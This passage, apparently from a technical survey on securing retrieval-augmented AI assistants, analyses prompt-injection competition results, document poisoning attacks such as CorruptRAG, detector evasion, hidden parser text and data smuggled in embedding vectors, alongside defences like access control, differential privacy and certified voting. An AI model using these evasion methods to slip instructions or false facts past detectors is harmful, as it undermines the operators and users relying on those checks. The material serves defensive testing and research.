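| Ten emails found by a search | 46 | 86 | 518 |
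| Search, plus a figure to extract | 55 | 165 | 535 |

The simplest setting took the most attempts, probably because teams developed their attacks there and reused them in the others. Teams also differed widely from the averages. The search stopped few submissions in this competition, since about 362,000 of the 370,724 made in the first round reached the model across all four settings. Participants knew the subject of the user's question, which made it easier to write an email that the search would find.

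### When layers work better than independence predicts

In the first round, 3,018 submissions (0.8%) achieved every goal. Detectors stopped about 21,400 others that would have done so, or about 88% of the attacks that the model failed to resist.

The submissions that avoided detection were less effective. About 4% of them made the assistant use its sending tool, compared with 19% of those that a detector flagged. An attacker may have to disguise an instruction to get it past a detector, and the disguise can make the model less likely to follow the instruction. This is the opposite of a common-cause failure, because passing one layer makes an attack less likely to pass the next.

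The size of this effect is uncertain because the undetected group includes every submission to the Spotlighting levels, which had no detector, as well as messages that participants sent only to learn how the system worked. Poisoning may not involve the same trade-off, because a false statement does not need to be disguised in the same way.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also reran the detectors on 25,323 distinct first-round submissions that had made the assistant use its tool. The LLM judge alone detected 99.4%, and combining it with Prompt Shield and two versions of TaskTracker raised this to 99.8%, reducing the number missed from about 150 to about 50. These low miss rates are not directly comparable with a team success rate of 16.6%, because participants had written many of the emails to beat other defences and nobody could revise an email after the combination caught it.

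Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. The organisers set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. If three detectors each flagged 5% independently, together they would flag 14.3% of harmless emails. Overlap between the detectors would lower this figure, making them less disruptive to ordinary use, though it also makes them less effective against attacks.

### Where layering held up

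The second round of LLMail-Inject provides some of the best evidence for layering under adaptive attack. The organisers updated the detectors, rewrote the judge's instructions and added a blocklist that covered successful attacks from the first round and paraphrases of them. Participants made 90,916 submissions, of which 306 succeeded, none of them against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on.

A leaderboard reproduced in the paper shows how many teams solved each level in the simplest retrieval setting. With GPT-4o-mini, six teams beat Prompt Shield, three beat the LLM judge and none beat the full combination. With the weaker Phi-3 model, 23 teams beat Prompt Shield, six beat the judge and three beat the combination. The same layers therefore gave different protection depending on the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues report the number of submissions for the whole round but not for the GPT-4o-mini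 combination that nobody beat, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on its ASR.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports an even stronger result against poisoned facts, with an attack success rate of zero in three groups of adaptive tests with all layers on. Its retrieval layer accepts only documents on a manifest, a list of approved sources. In one run, the initial search found about 55 planted passages per poisoned query, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

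In every configuration that included the retrieval layer, the share of planted material retrieved fell from 96.9% to zero, so this layer alone could explain why no attacks succeeded. It removed the planted documents because they were not on the approved list, without judging whether they were true. It would not protect against an attacker who could change an approved document or add a new one to the list.

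The study's other main layer checks each sentence of the answer against the cited evidence and declines to answer if it can't confirm one. It declined on 76% of all queries and 73% of those without poison. In one control group, switching on every layer reduced fully successful attacks from 15.7% to zero but raised the rate of disrupted answers from 52.8% to 88.4%, as the system replaced wrong answers with refusals.

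Kumar and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero for RAGuard, but the inference-time check had also reached zero without the trained retriever, so the result is not evidence that layering helps.

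## Which controls give a guarantee, and on what assumptions?

In the experiments described so far, testers could only estimate a control's strength by attacking it, and they could not rule out a better attack. Other controls restrict what the attacker can do by design. An assistant without access to the accounting software can't pay a malicious invoice, however skilfully the attacker wrote it, whereas an injection classifier has to recognise the invoice as malicious. For some controls, designers can prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve, called a certified bound, which is valid as long as stated assumptions hold. Testers then mainly need to check those assumptions.

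| Control | What it limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation before retrieval | Which documents can reach the model for each user | The permissions in the index are correct and current |
| Differential privacy | How much the answers reveal about any one record | The system accounts for every answer, and a "record" matches what needs protecting |
| Separate answers and a vote | How far a few corrupted passages can change an answer | The attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages |
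| Separating reading from acting | What planted text can make the system do | The restrictions apply to every route between the components |

### Authorisation before retrieval

The system stores a list of permitted users or groups with each passage and searches only the passages that the user may read. The retriever computes R(q, D_u) instead of R(q, D), where D_u is the part of the corpus that user u may read. If the board paper on redundancies is outside a junior employee's D_u, the model never receives it, so it can't reveal it.

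The system has to apply access restrictions before it ranks passages. If it first picks the five closest passages and then removes those the employee may not read, protected passages can take places that readable ones would have filled. A filter on the finished answer gives weaker protection, because it has to recognise protected content that the model may have paraphrased.

To test the rule, the firm can run the leakage test with canary documents on pairs of accounts that differ in only one right, such as membership of the personnel group. The tester then edits the protected document and repeats the questions. The edit should not change what the account without the right retrieves. Each pair tests only one rule, so the firm needs pairs for departments, projects, individual files and any exceptions.

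These tests can pass on the day of installation and fail a week later, because many systems copy permissions into the index and update the copy on a schedule. The firm therefore also has to test changes:

| Change | Expected result | Fault that the test can find |
|---|---|---|
| An employee leaves the personnel group | The account stops retrieving personnel files | The index or login session keeps the old membership |
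| A manager restricts a file that was open to everyone | Only the permitted accounts retrieve it | The index keeps the old permissions |
| Someone deletes or withdraws a contract | No account retrieves any part of it | Passages, summaries or stored answers outlast the original |
| An employee gains a right | The account retrieves the new files | The rule blocks legitimate use |

The tester repeats the query after each change and records when the last forbidden retrieval occurs. If the index updates daily at 2 a.m. and a manager withdraws an employee's access to a file at 9 a.m., the employee can keep reading it through the assistant for 17 hours. The test should include stored answers and conversation histories, because an answer prepared for a director could reach a junior employee without a new search.

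### What "provably secure" encryption proves

Encryption can enforce the same access rules on stored data. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, encrypt each user's private documents and their vectors before storing them. When the user logs in, the system decrypts the documents, adds the public ones and searches them as usual.

The proof of confidentiality covers an attacker who sees only the stored data. It assumes that the encryption method is sound and that trusted hardware protects the keys while the system runs. This is useful against a stolen disk. But the retriever and the model work on decrypted text, so the proof doesn't cover what the model does with it. If an authorised user uploads a notice with a false bank account, the system encrypts it, decrypts it and gives it to the model unchanged.

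The proof about tampering also covers only the decryption key, not the encrypted document. Each private entry in the main scheme includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its decryption key, and the proof shows that an attacker can't easily find a different key with the same hash. But an attacker can alter the encrypted document without changing the key, and the encryption method, AES-CBC, doesn't detect such changes by itself. For public documents, the system uses a code calculated from the content, which can reveal later changes but not whether the document was true when the administrator approved it.

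Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 0% for ten leakage attacks and eight poisoning attacks on four datasets. In the leakage tests, they put 90 question-and-answer pairs in a public store and ten in a private one that the attacker couldn't open. The attacker's searches therefore never included the private documents, so the tests check the separation of the stores but not whether the model would reveal private text it was given. The results tables include no undefended system, so there is no positive control to show that the attacks work without the defence. For the poisoning tests, the paper defines recall as the share of poisoned samples that the defence detects, yet it presents a recall of zero as a success.

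### Differential privacy for retrieved records

Access rules either give the model a document or withhold it. Xu and colleagues describe a more difficult case, in which a document may support an answer but the system must not reveal it beyond what a policy permits. A hospital might want its assistant to learn from patients' records without exposing any one patient. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much the system's output can depend on a single record:

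Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the system, D and D′ are two corpora that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible outputs. The number ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, the output can multiply an observer's odds that the record is present by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, odds of 1 to 1 can rise to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

| Total ε | Odds multiplied by at most | A 50% guess rises to at most |
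|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The limit applies to honest users too. Suppose the building firm's assistant would get Norland Timber's payment terms right 1% of the time without the contract. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the contract can raise this to at most 2.7%. Differential privacy therefore suits questions that many records help to answer, but is poorly suited to looking up a fact found in only one document.

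Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, divide the retrieved documents into groups that vote on each next word or part of a word, and add random noise to the vote. To reduce the privacy loss, their system, DPSparseVoteRAG, uses the private vote only where the documents change what the model would write. It gave better answers than a model without retrieval at an ε of about 10. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces DP-KSA, which privately selects keywords and writes the answer from those alone. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DP-KSA begins to beat a model without retrieval at an ε of about 2.

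Stronger protection can make the documents useless. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) tested DPSparseVoteRAG with GPT-2, a small, older model, on emails from the energy company Enron. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better, and the number of leaks when an attacker repeated queries.

| System | Perplexity | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 3.31 | 0 |
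| Unprotected RAG | 2.87 | 13 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 1 | 42.17 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 5 | 4.22 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 10 | 2.96 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 20 | 2.83 | 2 |

At ε = 1 and ε = 5, the operator would have done better to leave the emails out. At ε = 10, the system was useful and leaked nothing in the test, but the formal limit is very weak. The evidence of safety comes mainly from the failed attack, as it would for an ordinary filter.

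### How repeated queries use up the protection

Privacy losses add up across answers, so five answers at ε = 1 each can have a total loss of 5, which can raise a 50% guess to 99.3%. For 100 answers at ε = 1, the simple sum is 100. Zhang calculates that the tightest general formula lowers this only to about 83.5, with a δ of one in a million. A published ε for a single answer therefore doesn't describe the total privacy loss of a service that answers many questions.

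*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. The system draws on that budget only when the document is relevant enough to pass a threshold, and stops using the document once the budget runs out. This method answered hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, whereas the paper found that adding up the privacy loss from each answer could require a total ε of 1,000 to reach reasonable quality.

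Zhang, who co-wrote both *Private-RAG* and the paper on DPSparseVoteRAG, notes that the reported results allowed each document to be used only once. That worked on Natural Questions, where the retriever selected most documents for only one or two of the 100 questions. At the building firm, the assistant could no longer use the Norland Timber contract after the first question about it. DP-SynRAG avoids this by creating an artificial corpus once, under differential privacy, and answering every question from it. The privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of questions, but details left out of the artificial corpus won't appear in any answer.

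Two common features of RAG systems can undermine the guarantee. First, one person may have several records. Zhang shows that an ε of 10 per document gives a patient with 20 records only the much weaker general bound of 200. Second, the assistant may display its sources. Anyone who sees a document displayed knows that the corpus contains it, so the chance of showing any identifiable document must not exceed δ. This limit conflicts with using visible sources to help people notice a poisoned answer.

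A tester can check a claimed ε by building two copies of the corpus that differ in one canary document. The tester asks both copies the same questions and tries to tell from the answers which copy contains the canary. If α and β are the error rates in the two directions, the guarantee requires

α + e^ε × β ≥ 1 − δ, and the same with α and β exchanged

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a tester whose false-positive and false-negative rates are equal must be wrong at least 27% of the time. If the tester reliably does better over many fresh trials, the differential privacy claim is false. At ε = 10, the minimum falls to about 0.005%, so even a tester who almost always detects the canary might not contradict the claim.

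### Answering from each passage separately

Voting can also limit how much a few false passages change an answer, as long as the votes don't all depend on the same documents, as they did in TriShieldRAG. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which a corrupted passage can affect only its own vote.

Suppose the building firm's assistant retrieves ten passages about an insulation standard. Eight support answer A, one supports answer B, and one abstains because it contains nothing relevant. An attacker does the most damage by turning A votes into B votes:

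| Corrupted passages | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | B |

Each corrupted passage reduces A's lead of seven votes by at most two. Three corrupted passages therefore can't change the result, whatever the attacker writes, but four can. The calculation guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and A may still be incorrect.

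A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions, but free text can express the same answer in many ways. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each passage's answer and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes the final answer using only the frequent keywords. In the short-answer tests, when all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of them to be kept. One corrupted passage could therefore help a keyword from a single genuine answer reach that threshold, but couldn't get a keyword accepted if no genuine answer contained it.

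To certify a test question, a program generates the final answer for every set of keywords the attacker could cause, and takes the worst result. If there are too many sets to check, the program counts the question as unprotected. Xiang and colleagues certified 100 questions from each question set and 50 biography requests. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages, using a plain vote for multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest.

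| Task | Accuracy without defence or attack | RobustRAG without attack | Certified with one corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Certified accuracy ranged from 31% to 38% on recent news and from 26% to 36% on Natural Questions, across the two models in the main results and both ways of combining short answers. For the 31% in the table, the proof covers only the 31 particular questions counted. As an estimate for similar questions, the 31% figure has a 95% interval of about 22% to 41%.

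Attack tests give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the same system on Natural Questions with one injected or poisoned passage, it still answered 55% of the questions correctly, so its true worst-case accuracy on those questions lies between 31% and 55%. The defence reduced the success rate of injection attacks from 93% to 10%.

The certificate applies to test questions with known answers and clean passages, so a clerk can't use it to judge whether the answer on the screen is safe. Reading passages separately also made the system 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. The loss of accuracy can be larger when an answer combines several documents. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that without an attack RobustRAG reduced accuracy from 73% to 57% on HotpotQA but raised it from 82% to 87% on MS-MARCO.

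### When the vote protects nothing

Xiang and colleagues could not certify any answers when five of the ten passages were corrupted. The PoisonedRAG attack plants five texts per question, which helps explain why it still succeeded 31% of the time against RobustRAG in the benchmark of 13 attacks. A tester should therefore plant as many texts as an attacker realistically could and count how many reach the model for each question.

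The guarantee covers a set number of malicious passages, so an attacker could win the vote in the example above with a single document if the system splits it into four passages. The firm can prevent this by allowing one vote per document or, better, per independent source. It also has to check how many genuine passages support each answer. If only one contract states Norland Timber's payment terms, a single false notice can tie the vote or replace the contract in the search results.

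Voting protects the final answer but not any actions the model takes while reading the passages. If the model can use tools while it reads a passage, an injected instruction needs to succeed in only one of the ten separate readings to trigger an action. The operator should therefore remove all tools from this step.

Later systems are designed to lose less information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also generates an answer from each document, but then uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict, favours higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives their full text to the model that writes the final answer.

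The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the second model makes few mistakes. With ten documents, two of them corrupted, the model's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between genuine answers must be below 6.25%. With 20 documents, four of them corrupted, it must be below 3.1%. Shen and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 91% for this model on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures also count other kinds of error, so they don't show whether the model meets these limits. An operator would have to measure the rate of false contradictions on its own documents.

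*PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. It mainly addresses poisoned text, not prompt injection. Even for poisoning, a small change in meaning can cause a large loss. For example, a notice with one wrong digit in the bank account number means almost the same as the genuine notice but can send a payment to the wrong account.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

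The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, so they should design systems to limit its consequences. For example, a program outside the model can enforce a payment rule even when the model follows an injected instruction.

The simplest limit is to remove tools that a task doesn't need. If the assistant needs to handle payments, the firm can separate the component that reads invoices from the one that pays them. The first component has no tools and may return only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. An ordinary program rejects anything else, looks up the supplier's bank account in the firm's own register, and sends large payments to a manager for approval. An injected instruction can still make the first component return a wrong amount, but it can't add a bank account or send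 an email.

In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), Mohanty and colleagues apply this separation to answering questions. One component turns documents into structured claims, a second checks the claims against each other, and the component that writes the answer receives only verified claims. The final component therefore never reads a persuasive or malicious passage directly, but each question takes three or four model calls in sequence. A false bank account number can still pass as a well-formed claim, especially if the attacker plants several documents that agree.

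Separation reduces flexibility. If an invoice contains an unusual but legitimate request, the three fields cannot hold it, and an employee has to handle it. If the firm adds a free-text field to solve this, the attacker can again send instructions to the next component.

Testers can check this kind of control without finding a successful injection. They replace the reader with a program that returns the most harmful values the format allows, and then with one that breaks the format. The separation has failed if either program causes a forbidden payment. Even if both tests pass, the firm still has to check for other ways invoice text could reach the acting component, such as an error message that copies it into the prompt. The firm should also run genuine invoices through the system and count how many now need manual work.

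### When the permissions or labels are wrong

Even if every proof in this section is correct, the controls may not make the firm much safer. If someone saves the board paper in a folder open to all staff, the access rule will correctly let the junior employee read it. If the supplier register contains a criminal's bank account, the payment program will send the money there. Access rules also don't stop an employee from misusing valid rights.

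Each guarantee also covers only one property, so differential privacy doesn't make an answer true and voting doesn't keep a document secret. An operator that needs both accuracy and secrecy can't simply combine the two guarantees. DPSparseVoteRAG, for example, protects individual documents only while its sources stay hidden, but an operator may want to show them so that users can check the answer.

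The proofs do have the limits these objections describe, but wrong permissions are easier to look for than an unknown attack. The firm can draw documents at random and compare their permissions with what the owners intended. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, that could still mean 1,000 with the wrong permissions. Since one exposed board paper may cause more harm than hundreds of exposed manuals, the firm should check all of its most sensitive files and sample only the rest.

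## Which threats do the usual layers leave uncovered?

An operator can get good results from every control it tests and still be exposed to a threat that none of them addresses. Attack tests cover only the attacks that somebody ran, and each guarantee covers only one property. To find the gaps, the operator has to list the evidence for every combination of threat and control.

### The coverage matrix

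A coverage matrix lists threats in rows and controls in columns. Each cell records the best evidence that the control reduces the threat. "Adaptive" means testers used an adaptive attacker, and "static" means they used a fixed list of attacks. "Assumed" means the operator expects the control to help but nobody has tested it. "None" means there is no test and no good reason to expect the control to help.

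Suppose the building firm draws up a matrix for its assistant. The source check in the table compares each answer with the passages it is based on.

| Threat | Supplier rule | Access rules | Retrieval filter | Injection classifier | Source check | Manager's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an invoice | Static | None | None | Adaptive | None | Static |
| Several false notices from an outsider | Static | None | Static | None | None | Assumed |
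| One false notice from a supplier's stolen account | None | None | Assumed | None | None | Assumed |
| An employee alters a figure in a genuine contract | None | None | None | None | None | Assumed |
| Text that people can't see but the software extracts | Assumed | None | None | Assumed | None | Assumed |
| Answers from a deleted document | None | Assumed | None | None | None | None |
| Inference from many permitted questions | None | None | None | None | None | None |
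| Data hidden in the index's vectors | None | None | None | None | None | None |

All five tests concern the first two threats. Even if the attack success rate (ASR) were zero in every test, the firm would learn nothing about the other six threats. In the last two rows, the residual risk equals the inherent risk, but no ASR shows this because nobody ran those attacks.

Some empty cells are expected, since access rules aren't meant to stop hidden instructions. The firm should look for rows with no test and rows that depend on a single control. For example, the manager's approval is the only control against losses from an altered contract, and it covers payments but not a wrong delivery date. Each tested cell should also include the result. Otherwise, a classifier that adaptive attackers beat 90% of the time would have the same entry as one that withstood them.

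### An altered figure in a genuine document

Suppose an employee with editing rights changes the discount in Norland Timber's contract from 12% to 2%. The contract comes from an approved source and contains no instructions to the model, and the assistant's answer matches it exactly, so checks on all three would pass. Retrieval filters that compare embeddings are also unlikely to catch the edit, because it barely changes the document's embedding.

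*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) measured how little a passage's embedding moves when a figure in it changes. When a tax deduction was raised from $22,500 to $72,500, the old and new passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Across 100 edited passages from US tax authority (IRS) publications, the average similarity was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974. On 174 edits to passages in a government style, two embedding models gave averages of 0.9989 and 0.9979. Larger changes in the figure did not move the embedding further.

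Many embedding models average the representations of a document's n tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the altered figure occupies t of them, Patil derives the limit

‖E(d′) − E(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) × B

where d and d′ are the original and edited documents, and B is the largest change in any one token's representation. A figure that takes up three of 300 tokens could therefore move the average by at most 1% of B. Patil presents this as a proof, but it assumes that the other 297 representations stay the same. In current embedding models they depend on the surrounding text, so they change too. The measurements are better evidence than the proof.

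Patil's defence, RAGShield, extracts each figure together with what it refers to and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the corpus. It detected all 430 edits to real tax documents, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. But Patil edited only the 86 kinds of figure that appeared in at least two passages. The other 113 kinds had no second passage to compare with, and most terms in the building firm's contracts would also lack one. Patil also made five edits to each kind, so the 430 results are not independent. Counting each kind once raises the 95% upper bound on the miss rate from Patil's 1% to 3.4%.

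When Patil tried to evade RAGShield, 43 of 139 attempts (31%) succeeded, each time because the software did not recognise a number in an unusual format. RAGShield is also weaker against an insider who can edit several documents. In a separate test, its detection rate fell from 83% with three correct sources to 46% with three false ones. Patil reports no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but these contained none of the kinds of figures RAGShield checks, so the test doesn't show how often it would flag a legitimate price change.

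The firm could cover part of this gap without new software by having a second employee approve changes to prices and payment terms, and by keeping the approved values in a register that the employee who requests a change can't edit.

### One well-placed false document

Many defences against poisoning rely on genuine documents outnumbering false ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. It succeeded 84–98% of the time across three question sets and four GPT models, the newest being GPT-4o-mini. The attacker knew the question and its correct answer but had no access to the retriever, the model or the existing documents.

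CorruptRAG exploits models' tendency to trust information that appears recent, so adding correct passages does little to stop it. On Natural Questions, with each attack limited to one text, this defence lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's two versions still succeeded 80% and 81% of the time. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of genuine texts.

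The results also weaken the study's argument that PoisonedRAG needs a majority of the retrieved passages. With a single poisoned text and no defence, the version of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever succeeded 52–83% of the time, probably because few correct passages were retrieved alongside that text. In a sample of 50 questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five retrieved. At the building firm, one contract may be the only genuine source, so a false notice would often compete with just one correct passage.

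This gap is only partial, because TrustRAG and RobustRAG stopped most attempts with one version of CorruptRAG in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. But those tests were static, and CorruptRAG's texts include the target question word for word. A filter might detect the copied question but miss a false document that lacks it.

### Text that only the parser extracts

Before the system splits a document into passages, a parser extracts the text from the file. An employee who approves an invoice looks at the page, but the model receives the parser's output, which can include text that is invisible on the page. A rule about registered suppliers checks only who sent the file. An injection classifier can help if it scans the parser's output, but it detects instructions and would probably miss a false price.

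There is much less published evidence on attacks through the document parser than on ordinary poisoning. Patil's overview of attacks gives a success rate of 74.4% for PhantomText, a toolkit that hides text in documents. This figure doesn't show how well the attack would work against a particular firm's parser and filters. Because attackers reach the parser only through uploaded documents, an operator who lists threats by entry point could easily overlook it.

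The firm can test whether hidden text reaches the index by submitting a canary document with a harmless marker that is invisible on the page. If the marker enters the index, human review of the page does not control this threat. Comparing the parser's output with text recognised from an image of the page would catch many cases of hidden text, but recognition errors would also cause false alarms.

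### Answers that outlast their source

*ConfusedPilot* (2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot exposed a deleted document because it kept answering from a stored copy. Copilot still linked to the source, but the link was dead. It ran a compliance check before showing the answer, but the check did not test whether the document still existed.

Access rules can miss a file that was shared by mistake and then withdrawn, because the change applies to the original file while the assistant reads a copy. Suppose a director at the building firm shares the board paper by mistake and withdraws it ten minutes later, before anyone has opened it. With ordinary file sharing, nothing would have leaked. But if the assistant indexed the paper before the withdrawal, it may keep using it to answer questions.

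Deleting a document can also protect an attacker. If the document was false, the assistant may keep repeating its contents, and the user cannot follow the dead link to find out who wrote it. The operator therefore needs to keep its own record of each document's author and upload time, even after the document is deleted.

*ConfusedPilot* dates from August 2024, so its findings may no longer apply to Copilot. The last section's test for withdrawn documents can detect the same fault in other systems if the firm includes files that were available only briefly.

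### What many permitted questions reveal

Access rules control which passages an employee can retrieve, but they don't prevent the employee from working out confidential information by combining many permitted answers. A junior employee at the firm might ask how many laptops, training places and software licences each department has ordered for next year. Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they could reveal which department faces redundancies. A leakage test with canary documents would not detect this, because the employee never retrieves the board paper.

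Membership inference also works through permitted questions. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that judge whether a document is in the corpus by how well the system reconstructs its missing parts. These attacks work considerably better if the attacker can also see the probabilities the model assigns to its output. In extraction attacks, attackers can use earlier answers to guide later questions towards parts of the corpus they haven't seen. Nouyep and colleagues cite research in which such attacks succeeded with questions that looked harmless, so a filter that checks each question separately has little to detect.

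Few defences work across a whole sequence of questions. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers describe attacks that target many questions or records, either by poisoning a whole topic or by extracting unknown content. Only two of the 56 defence papers describe protection against such attacks. One introduces DP-SynRAG, which uses an artificial corpus, and the other introduces SEAL-Tag, which tracks what a series of answers reveals in combination. Of 15 evaluation studies, only KE-Bench focuses on these attacks.

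Existing results are also hard to compare, because some studies report how well an attacker guesses membership and others report how much text or personal data the attacker recovers. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the corpus recovered and the number of queries used. The firm could also test inference by giving a tester an ordinary account, 200 questions and a list of ten protected facts to discover. A second tester without access to the assistant should attempt the same list, since some facts may be easy to guess.

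### Data hidden in embeddings

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) examines an insider who can add documents to the index and read its backups but can't take the documents out of the company. The insider encodes stolen data as small changes to the vectors, then recovers it from a backup. Data loss prevention software inspects files and network traffic, but it doesn't interpret the numbers in a vector. The altered vectors can still retrieve the right passages, so users may not notice the change.

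Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on 27 clean vectors, then tested them on 41 clean vectors and altered versions of the same 41. Adding moderate random noise gave areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.86 and 1.00, where 1.00 is perfect separation. Rotating the vectors by a small angle gave 0.50 for both detectors, which is no better than guessing. Rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so it leaves little for these detectors to pick up. The result was the same in tests on more than 26,000 passages.

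The undetected rotations carry little data, however. One detector reached an AUC of about 0.92 with a payload of 256 bytes and at least 0.99 with 512 bytes. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* gives a theoretical maximum of roughly 1,920 bytes per vector, far above the payloads that the detector already caught. But the article also reports that attackers who knew the detectors could evade them entirely, so the detectors are not a reliable control on their own.

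Wanger reviewed vendor documentation for seven vector stores and found no built-in check on vector integrity in any of them. Wanger proposes VectorPin, which signs each vector when the system creates it, so that any later change invalidates the signature. The insider Wanger considers can write to the ingestion pipeline, and could defeat the scheme by getting an altered vector signed. To prevent this, the firm would have to run the signing in a component that the insider can't change.

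A simpler check is to recompute the vectors for a random sample of passages and compare them with the stored ones. The comparison would have to be very precise, because the small rotation left a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimal places. Since the attack requires so much access, a small building firm that has seen this risk in the matrix might reasonably decide to accept it.

### Why the entry point gets so little attention

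Several of these gaps arise when content is added to the corpus or changed there. The survey by Xu and colleagues found the greatest imbalance between attack and defence research at this stage.

| Main point of attack or defence | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved context and generation | 1 | 21 |
| Access and confidentiality | 16 | 19 |

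Only two of the four defence papers in the first row try to establish where content came from before the system relies on it. The other two trace a false answer back to the passage responsible, which helps with clean-up but happens after the first user has read the answer. Patil points out that establishing a document's origin also doesn't stop an authorised insider, because the insider's edits carry a valid signature.

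The counts exaggerate the gap in one respect, because Xu and colleagues assigned each paper to a single point even though many of the 33 defences at retrieval and generation also aim to stop poisoned documents. But those defences often assume that false documents look unusual or lack support, which isn't true of a genuine contract with one altered figure. The proportions also depend on the selection of papers, since experts chose 132 of 552 eligible works and added three more. Ordinary measures such as version histories and approval of edits may be common in companies without appearing in this research.

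### What the risk frameworks base their entries on

An operator can take the rows of a matrix from several existing frameworks that list threats to RAG systems and match them with mitigations. Nouyep and colleagues compare their catalogue with earlier work, including the Top 10 list for language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They also describe frameworks by Ammann and colleagues (2025), Arzanipour and colleagues (2025) and Bodea and colleagues (2026).

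| Framework | What it covers | Basis of its entries |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2025) | Ten risk categories for all language model applications | Consensus among practitioners |
| Ammann and colleagues | 11 RAG risks and 13 mitigations | Risk assessment built on existing standards, with three example uses |
| Arzanipour and colleagues | Membership inference, extraction and poisoning | Formal definitions, with a formal analysis mainly of differential privacy |
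| Bodea and colleagues | Privacy risks and mitigations | Review of 72 publications, with scores for relevance and maturity |
| Nouyep and colleagues | 41 risks and 72 mitigations | 43 publications, standards and logical deduction |

The framework by Ammann and colleagues records only whether a mitigation applies to a risk. Nouyep and colleagues also label each link between a mitigation and a risk with its source, which can be a defence paper, the defence section of an attack paper, a catalogue of software weaknesses, a standard or logical deduction. They link 11 mitigations to corpus poisoning, but this number doesn't show how many would stop an attack. They note that adaptive attackers have already bypassed some proposed mitigations, such as perplexity filters. One person extracted the entries, and nobody has yet validated their catalogue on deployed systems.

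The catalogue is more useful for choosing rows. It filters risks by six properties of a system, such as whether outsiders can submit documents and whether the model runs in the cloud. For example, graph poisoning doesn't apply to a system without a knowledge graph, while a cloud-hosted model makes three confidentiality risks more serious. The filter may not shorten the list much, since 40 of the 41 risks still applied in an example with a public shopping assistant that handles images. The catalogue also treats attacks one at a time, so the firm has to add combinations itself, such as a stolen supplier account used to plant a false notice.

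Five of the 41 risks have no mitigation in the catalogue: graph poisoning, documents that contain only part of the correct answer, contradictions between passages, covert advertising and one form of denial of service. These gaps may reflect the choice of publications rather than a lack of defences. ReliabilityRAG, for instance, checks for contradictions. A mitigation's presence in the catalogue also doesn't show that it works in a particular system. Xu and colleagues recommend testing a separate control at each point of attack against an attacker who knows everything about that control except its secrets, such as keys. A mitigation taken from any of these frameworks should enter the building firm's matrix as "assumed" until the firm has tested it.

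## What have failures of deployed assistants shown?

Most entries in a coverage matrix come from laboratory tests or from what people expect a control to do. Published failures of commercial assistants add evidence about how controls perform in real use, where an attack also involves the browser, the file storage and the other software around the model. Security researchers found most of the cases below by looking for flaws, and customers noticed one during ordinary use.

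### EchoLeak: one email against four controls

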